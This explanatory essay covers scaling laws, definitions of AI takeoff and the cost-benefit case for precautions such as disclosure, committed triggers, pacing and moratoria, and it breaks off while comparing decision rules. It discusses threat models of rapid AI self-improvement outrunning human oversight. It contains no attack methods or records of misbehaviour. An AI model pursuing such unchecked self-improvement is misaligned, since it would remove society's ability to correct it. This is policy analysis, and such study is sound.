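# How much evidence about scaling justifies precautions against rapid AI takeoff

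## What scaling and takeoff mean, and which precautions are at issue

Scaling means improving artificial intelligence (AI) models by making them larger and training them with more computing power and data. Scaling and better algorithms account for most of the progress since about 2020 in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI abilities improve rapidly because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Some researchers expect a takeoff within a few years and want companies or governments to take costly precautions beforehand. Others expect useful AI but no takeoff. The two groups disagree about the facts and about how much evidence would justify those precautions.

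### What scaling predicts

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers split a large body of writing into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the model repeatedly estimate which token comes next. The estimates depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the correct token slightly more probable each time. Researchers measure the amount of training data in tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

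Algorithmic progress is any improvement that produces a better model from the same number of operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this by saying that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

Training lowers a score called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. For every token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next; the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The best-known formula for it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a curve to their final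 losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

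If a developer increases a model's parameters tenfold without adding training data, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a total loss of about 1.94. At 700 billion parameters, the penalty is 0.038 and the loss about 1.89. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by a little over 2%, and the next tenfold increase in size would lower it by less than half as much. How much a 2% improvement matters depends on what the better predictor can do, which the formula doesn't measure.

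The formula was immediately useful for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

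Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the colours of a published chart. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their correction hardly changes α (ten times the parameters now leaves 45% of the size penalty), but it raises β to about 0.37, so ten times the data leaves 43% of the data penalty rather than 52%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers now deliberately go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

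Loss still falls as scale grows, but it is harder to say which abilities a lower loss brings. Models that reach the same loss tend to have similar abilities, and according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) this holds even across different architectures, provided the mix of training data stays the same. But a particular ability can change erratically as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or was too noisy to forecast. A second set of models, which they used to check whether trends carry over between studies, stops at a billion parameters, and they allow that better methods may fix part of the problem. Some of the jumps become more gradual under a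 different scoring rule, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance as an open challenge.

However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which task accuracy follows simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions, as well as studies in which models with similar compute differ widely because of what their developers did after pretraining. Loss does not measure any effect of that later work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence that the next base model will predict text better, but poor evidence about when a particular ability, such as running a research project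 unaided, will arrive.

### Takeoff and how to time it

The classic measure of takeoff speed, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all the cognitive work that people do, and superintelligence, which does it far better than people. Bostrom classed takeoffs as slow, medium or fast by this measure and, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts, thought a slow one reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate. However, it is hard to know when to start measuring. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI can be recognised only in retrospect, since a system's effects depend heavily on the setting where people use it.

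Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that needs no definition of AGI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. An advantage of this test is that economists already measure output. However, as Davidson points out, AI abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy delay any effect on output. Anyone relying on national accounts would then recognize the takeoff too late.

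In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and centuries' worth of technology follow in months, weeks or even days. On what people in the field call the slow view, the feedback also needs factories, chips and power plants, so it takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff, and think automation will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

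Her yardstick shows why speed matters so much. A country with a six-month lead in AI can dictate to everyone else if that lead turns into centuries in weapons, but not if it stays at six months. The yardstick is less useful as an early warning, because on the fast view physical technology barely changes while software is improving rapidly. Takeoff as Bostrom times it would already have begun while neither Christiano's test nor Cotra's showed anything unusual.

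Watching AI progress itself is more useful for deciding on precautions. A fast takeoff here means that several years' worth of AI progress at earlier rates happens within about a year or less, mainly because AI is doing the AI research.

Nothing in that definition requires a sudden jump. "Slow takeoff" has long been used by specialists to mean a smooth one, and Raemon, the author of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that the label misleads everyone else. A smooth takeoff could well finish sooner by the calendar, he argues, since AI that is already useful helps to build its successors from early on. A simple case in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the arithmetic plain. Let AI be a perfect substitute for human labour, and let its output triple every year. With human output held at 100, the figures run like this:

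| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The economy nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary human growth completes the doubling. Only then does it double in a single year, so this takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test. Yet in year 2 the figures would look like a healthy boom, and three years later the economy would be more than three times as large. Tripling every year is an assumption, and real economies have bottlenecks. Davidson's model includes some bottlenecks and no sudden leap, but its median is still only about three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

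### The five claims

Getting from a falling loss curve to a case for precautions takes five claims:

1. The trends continue: more compute, more data and better algorithms go on producing better models.
2. The gains reach general ability, including the ability to do AI research.
3. Automated research speeds up AI progress.
4. The speed-up feeds itself and outruns society's response.
5. The result is harmful, and a precaution would reduce the harm.

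The scaling law provides evidence about claim 1 and almost none about the other claims. People who argue about "whether scaling works" are often arguing about claim 2 or claim 4 without realizing it.

Claim 2 also comes in degrees. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, distinguishes three degrees by asking what would happen if the humans left. At adequacy, AI research would continue without them, however feebly. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people would. At supremacy, research would go faster without the people. Cotra compares this with farming, where tractors have multiplied yields but a farm without people still produces nothing. An AI company can likewise get enormous help from AI and still fall short of adequacy, so the share of its code that AI writes does not establish whether it has reached that milestone. Cotra thought the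 companies were probably still short of adequacy in April 2026, though she expected them to reach it within a couple of years.

Claims 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. AP (2026) reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI assistance caused the doubling, the estimate supports claim 3. But if the pace then stayed at double, claim 4 would still be false, because it requires each gain in speed to help produce the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements could plausibly sustain this feedback even with a fixed stock of hardware. Those who think the feedback depends on factories producing more hardware expect more time to respond.

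Claim 5 combines a forecast of harm with a judgement about a remedy, and a reader can accept one without the other. *AGI is not a milestone* disputes the forecast. It argues that fears of catastrophe confuse what a system can do with the power people give it, and that there is no critical point after which humans can no longer stay in control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, evidence for the first four claims cannot by itself establish the fifth, because someone still has to show that a given measure would work.

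### The precautions, from cheapest to costliest

A precaution is a burdensome step that people take before anyone has proved the danger. The proposed precautions differ greatly in how burdensome they are and in how much of the argument linking scaling to rapid takeoff must hold to justify them.

| Precaution | What it involves | Claims it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish measures of their models and of how fast their research is moving | 1, as a serious possibility |
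| Resilience | Society limits damage whichever way AI develops, for example by hardening computer networks | 1 and 5 |
| Committed trigger | A company or government names an observation in advance and binds itself to act on it | 1, 2 and 5; the observation itself tests 3 or 4 |
| Pacing | Developers deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities advance, short of stopping | 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the part of 4 about outrunning society's response |
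| Moratorium | Developers stop advancing the frontier altogether | Nearly all, in a strong form |

The order is rough. A national programme to secure hospitals and power grids could easily cost more than a trigger that never fires.

Disclosure needs little evidence to justify it because it is useful even if fears of rapid takeoff are wrong, since the published numbers would show that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three such numbers, on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. But disclosure can also give away secrets, which limits what outsiders learn. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR got extensive access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However,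 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore could not check METR's conclusions, which rested on evidence that METR itself thought could be interpreted in several ways.

The case for resilience depends on AI being capable enough to do damage and on the protective measures working, but not on a takeoff. For example, a hospital that secures its network is also better protected against human criminals.

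A committed trigger imposes most of its burden only if the named observation occurs. Kaplan describes a proposal of this kind from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The other measurements are essential because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so a limit on loss alone would not restrict that gain. Pachocki's scheme is also a form of pacing, since a company that reached a limit early would have to wait.

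Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. His argument holds even without a runaway feedback loop, as long as capabilities are outgrowing safeguards and the extra time would be used to improve them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but disputes who should be in charge of slowing it, given that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to the remedy in claim 5, not to the first four claims.

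A moratorium gives up more of AI's benefits than the other precautions. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he warns that refusing to build it may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anyone who wants a full stop has to show that the harm it prevents would outweigh such losses, that all the developers who matter would keep to it, and that pacing would not be enough. The last requirement depends on claim 4 in its strongest form, because if progress stays slow enough for safeguards to catch up, a precaution that gives up less can be enough.

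## How probable a fast takeoff must be for a precaution to pay

A precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger, which is why people insure their houses against fire. The minimum probability that justifies a precaution depends on its cost (C), the loss it guards against (L) and the fraction of that loss it would avert (e).

Let p be the probability of the harm. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. With the precaution, society pays C whatever happens and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The precaution pays if C + p(1 − e)L is smaller than pL, which is the same as:

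p > C/(eL)

C/(eL) is the threshold probability. If a precaution costs 1 unit, the loss is 1,000 units and the precaution averts 10% of it, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Other values give very different answers:

| Size of the loss | Averts 50% | Averts 10% | Averts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the cost | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000 times the cost | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 times the cost | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

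These thresholds are for the probability of harm, and a fast takeoff might do no harm. If one in five fast takeoffs would cause the loss, and nothing else would, a 1% threshold for harm becomes a 5% threshold for fast takeoff. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is less likely to cause the loss would need a higher probability of takeoff to justify the precaution.

### Precautions that fail or backfire

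It is easy to overestimate e. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asks Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of fast takeoff, whether he would support a pause in AI development if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He would if the pause hindered attackers, but he thinks it could do so only if open models, which anyone can download, were not competitive with frontier models. Otherwise attackers would use an open model, and e would be close to zero however terrible smallpox is.

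A precaution can also increase the danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could do this. Work might move underground, to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. If the pause came too early and seemed pointless, people would be less willing to pause again when it mattered.

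Nobody knows in advance whether a pause will work, so e has to be an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a pause has a two-in-three chance of averting 20% of the loss and a one-in-three chance of making the loss 10% larger. On average it averts 10%, and the threshold in the example stays at 1%. At even odds it averts only 5% on average, and the threshold doubles to 2%. If the chance of success is one in three, the average is zero, and the pause would not be justified even if harm were certain. Improving the design of a precaution can strengthen the case for it as much as new evidence about takeoff does.

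### Lost benefits

C includes whatever people lose because AI arrives later, or never. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

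Those figures compare launching now with never launching, and they leave out future generations. When Bostrom includes the option of delay in his models, he often finds that it is best to pause for some months or a few years once a system is ready, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the system itself. He adds that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

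A delay forfeits the most when it is also most useful. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) points out that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence if it is also powerful enough to raise living standards enormously. If no such AI is coming, a delay forfeits far less. We should therefore separate the costs, C, that society incurs in any case from the benefits, B, that it loses only if a takeoff was coming. If p is now the probability of takeoff and L is the average loss from one, the threshold for p becomes C/(eL − B). If B is larger than eL, no probability of takeoff is high enough to justify the delay.

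Suppose a one-year delay would avert 10% of the danger. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, the delay would lose 62 million lives at most. If 20% of takeoffs would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save 160 million lives on average in the event of a takeoff. But if only 5% would, it would save 40 million and may lose more lives than it saves. Counting future generations would make the loss from a catastrophe (L) far larger, and a slower rollout of medical benefits would make the benefit lost to delay (B) smaller.

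The design of the precaution also affects B. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because companies could move researchers and computing power to applying AI in other fields and making it safer. But a ban on data centres would hold back useful applications as well as risky research.

### How much evidence it takes to cross the threshold

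If p is below the threshold, evidence can justify the precaution by raising p above it. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is if a fast takeoff is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest when written in odds. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

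Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a prior probability (the probability before the new evidence) of 2% and would support a precaution at 5%. The odds have to rise from 2:98 to 5:95, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of (5/95)/(2/98), or about 2.6. A ratio of 2 would raise the probability to only 3.9%, while a ratio of 5 would raise it to 9.3%.

The evidence required depends heavily on the prior. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs a likelihood ratio of about 53 to reach the same 5% threshold, while someone who starts at 6% needs no new evidence. Two people can therefore agree on the threshold and on what an observation shows, but still disagree about whether there is enough evidence.

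A ratio of 2.6 is also far weaker than the evidence that usually settles a scientific question. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that excludes informative but unreliable evidence to establish facts that people accept whatever their priors. Establishing facts this way is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. A likelihood ratio of 100 would raise someone's probability of a fast takeoff from 2% to 67%. If they think the precaution is worth taking at 5%, waiting for evidence that strong means waiting well past that threshold.

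However, much of the evidence about scaling has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Many people who expect no takeoff also expect pretraining loss to keep falling. If the chance of another year of falling loss is 95% when a takeoff is coming and 80% when it isn't, seeing the loss fall raises a 2% probability of takeoff only to 2.4%. If the loss stopped falling, the ratio would be 5% to 20%, and the probability would drop to about 0.5%. On these invented but plausible numbers, we would learn much more from an end to the trend than from its continuation.

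Observations are more useful when the two sides predict different results. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan look for such observations. Cotra suggests transfer learning, a model's ability to apply what it learned on one kind of task to another. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits the speed of AI development. That view is hard to turn into a yes-or-no forecasting question, but people could test it by agreeing on a set of indicators and judging which worldview fits them better.

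Several indicators can easily provide less evidence together than they seem to. Suppose five trends are rising: pretraining loss is improving, models are completing longer tasks, and scores are going up on a coding benchmark, a science benchmark and an index that merges many benchmarks. If each trend had a likelihood ratio of 2 and they were independent, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, enough to raise a probability of 2% to about 40%. But more compute and better algorithms push up all five, and the index partly consists of the other benchmarks. The ratio for each further trend should therefore measure how much likelier that trend is under takeoff than without it, *given the trends already counted*. If the first has a ratio of 2 and the other four add nothing new, the total is still 2, and the probability is 3.9%. If each of the four contributes a ratio of 1.2, the total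 is about 4.1 and the probability is 7.8%. With a 5% threshold, the precaution would be justified in the second case but not the first.

### Multiplying the five claims

Dependence between claims causes the opposite problem when people estimate p by multiplying the claims' probabilities. The case for a precaution can require all five claims in the chain from continuing trends to a preventable harm. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true seems to be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%.

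That multiplication is correct only if the claims are independent, or if each 50% is the chance that a claim is true given that the earlier ones are. Otherwise, the probability that five claims with a 50% chance each are all true can be anywhere from zero to 50%, reaching 50% if the claims must be either all true or all false.

In an intermediate case, there are even odds that machine intelligence faces no serious obstacle. Each claim has an 80% chance of being true if there is no such obstacle and a 20% chance if there is one. Each claim's overall probability is still 50%, but the probability that all five are true is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 16%. That is about five times the 3% we would get by treating the claims as independent. A similar connection seems likely between the claims about AI research. If AI becomes good enough to do that research by itself, it would be surprising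 if it didn't speed the research up.

Dependence between the claims can also lower their joint probability. Years of visible progress give governments and companies time to prepare, which makes it less likely that AI will advance faster than they can respond. A detailed story of how AI takes off can also seem more probable than it is, since each added detail could turn out to be false. The safest procedure is to estimate the probability of each claim assuming the previous ones are true, then multiply the estimates. For the five claims, estimates of 90%, 60%, 80%, 50% and 50% give a joint probability of about 11%.

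The estimates must also refer to the same dates. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims and notes that each combines a direction with a speed and scale. AI may have a 90% chance of eventually automating its own research but only a 30% chance of doing so within five years. The 30% figure is the relevant one for a precaution against a takeoff in those five years.

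The remedy in the fifth claim also needs to be kept out of p, because e already covers whether a precaution would reduce the harm. Including it in both would count the same doubt twice. Even the naive 3% is above the 1% threshold in the first example, so a critic who multiplies the claims to get 3% still has to show that the precaution costs too much or achieves too little.

### What economists' models imply

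Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* calculates how large an extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In effect, it applies the threshold formula to the most drastic precaution, which is never using the AI. That removes the whole risk, so e is 100%. C is the welfare gain people give up by not using the AI, and L is all the welfare they would have had with it.

In the fuller of his two models, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance that everyone dies immediately. From official valuations of life, Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth six times a year's average consumption. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

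| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while at γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has a ceiling. Under Jones's assumptions, an average American already has six-sevenths of that maximum, so even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh. After discounting, ordinary growth would eventually deliver about half of that gain anyway, which leaves one-fourteenth, the 7.1% in the table.

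The benefit of longer lives doesn't have this ceiling. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. The contrast is greater when people care more about the future. With a much lower discount rate and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and rises to 91% if it does. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a moratorium because they expect different medical gains from it.

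In Jones's simpler model, the danger builds up for as long as people use the AI, and a small difference in the yearly risk can greatly change how long it is best to use it. At γ = 1 and a 1% chance of extinction per year of use, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. At 2% a year, it is best to stop immediately. Jones made up both rates for illustration.

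He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. In 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had stopped the program from finding the best solution, and that in the corrected results a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it wasn't in the original.

Most precautions are less drastic than giving up AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI goes ahead and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. In his baseline, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending can at most halve it. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. Under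 these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He approximates that in the baseline case, some spending is justified once the risk exceeds about a third of 1%. If spending were five times less effective, that threshold would rise to about 1.7%, and the baseline risk would not justify any spending. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The finding that a selfish generation could rationally spend a lot against a 1% risk is more reliable, because it follows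 mainly from the value governments already put on a life.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. They assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median risk of existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back and face continuing damage worth one to five times their output. With the old technology growing by 2% a year, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

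In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Damage increases with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, however, faster growth means the technology should spread more quickly.

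Waiting is useful in this model because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. This is hard to apply to a fast takeoff because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, is equally likely to strike in any year, whereas the danger from AI may appear only above some level of capability. Twenty safe years with weaker systems would then be little evidence about the next year. The model also concerns how widely people use a technology, while a takeoff could happen inside a few AI companies.

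Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and this result is easier to apply here. In the threshold formula, a company that would bear a tenth of the loss has a threshold ten times society's, so a 5% danger could justify a precaution for the public but not for the company. They show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this early adoption. Where such taxes are impractical, governments could at least keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

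### Pascal's mugging

One worry about the formula is that a large enough L would justify any precaution. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe the stranger, but if you give the promise even a tiny probability of being true, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem like a good bet. Critics suspect that arguments for AI precautions work the same way.

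If L counts every person who might ever live, it could be ten trillion times the cost of a precaution. With e at 10%, the threshold would then be one in a trillion. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is one in a trillion or a thousand times lower, and e is just as hard to estimate at that level. For example, enforcing a pause could start a war that ends civilisation, and nobody could show that the chance of this is below one in a trillion. The formula then gives no reason to prefer the precaution to its opposite.

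But precautions can be justified without such a large L. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They reject the appeal to vast future populations as a guide for democratic governments because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Jones's figures illustrate the standard analysis. One per cent of US GDP is about $850 per person. If spending that much once would cut a risk to everyone's life by a tenth, and each life is worth $10 million, the spending is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.085%, or about one in 1,200. If it would cut the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold is 0.85%.

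Those are small probabilities, but societies act on risks of about that size. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. No exact probability marks where an argument turns into a mugging. At one in a thousand and above, the objection has little force, and a critic would do better to dispute the estimates of p, e or C. Below about one in a million, it is hard to see what evidence about AI could support the estimate. Informed people's estimates of p for AI differ so widely that they fall on both sides of most of the thresholds worked out here. Even if those people agreed on every cost and benefit, they might still be unable to use the formula together, and would need a rule that doesn't require a shared probability.

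## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

Informed people disagree too widely about how likely fast takeoff is for the threshold formula to rely on a single probability. Decision theorists have devised rules that need only a rough range of probabilities, or none at all. These rules can lead to different precautions on the same facts, so people who argue about how much evidence is enough are partly arguing about which rule to use.

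### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A roulette player faces risk. John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty include the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and how soon a new invention will become obsolete. People can still assign probabilities to such things. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on that number.

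It is more useful here to separate ambiguity from deep uncertainty, although *Introduction* (Weisbach, 2015), an essay on legal decisions, treats both terms and "Knightian uncertainty" as names for one problem. Under risk, people know the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they know the possible outcomes, but their evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Fast takeoff is at least ambiguous, and it is also deeply uncertain because people disagree about whether a chip shortage would hold back automated research and about how much future generations should count.

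Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat ambiguity differently from risk. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. You name a colour, draw a ball and win $100 if the colours match. Most people would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this. Someone with these preferences would have to think that the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of yielding red and also less than a 50% chance of yielding black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

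The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction because he thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Ellsberg's choosers are a counterexample. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that we can learn at most what someone believes from their choice, and that the belief may have no basis in evidence. He points out that his two Labradors also act on guesses about cars and strangers, yet can still face uncertainty. He asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer.

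However, Sunstein concedes that total ignorance of the probabilities is rare. More often people can set bounds, such as above 1% and below 5%, and those bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost.

### Four rules applied to one table

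The table below uses invented numbers to compare three policies in worlds where AI progress plateaus, stays gradual, or leads to a fast takeoff. "Continue" means developing AI with no special precautions. "Prepare" means continuing while spending on disclosure, resilience and safety research. "Pause" means stopping frontier development for some years. Higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Plateau | Gradual progress | Fast takeoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
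|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 90 | −1000 | −1000 | 900 |
| Prepare | 95 | 92 | −120 | −120 | 20 |
| Pause | 60 | 70 | −100 | −100 | 40 |

Preparing does slightly better than continuing under gradual progress because, for example, better-protected networks are useful against ordinary AI-assisted crime.

**Maximin** means choosing the policy whose worst payoff is highest. Here that is a pause, since −100 is better than −120 or −1000. The rule needs no probabilities, but it ignores every payoff in the table except each policy's worst. If a pause destroyed all the benefits of AI, so that its payoffs in the other two worlds were zero, maximin would still lead to a pause. Society would give up more than 90 points in those worlds, which may be likelier, to gain 20 in a takeoff.

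**Minimax regret** accounts for missed opportunities. A policy's regret in a given world is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any policy offers there. In a plateau world, pausing yields 60 and continuing yields 100, so pausing has a regret of 40. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is to prepare.

Minimax regret has a weakness: adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options the rule favours. Suppose someone adds a decades-long halt that yields −50 in a plateau, −50 under gradual progress and 0 in a takeoff. The best possible payoff in a takeoff is now 0, so the largest regret rises to 120 for preparing and 100 for pausing. The halt's largest regret is 150, so the rule still rejects it, but now favours pausing over preparing. An advocate could exploit this by padding the list of options.

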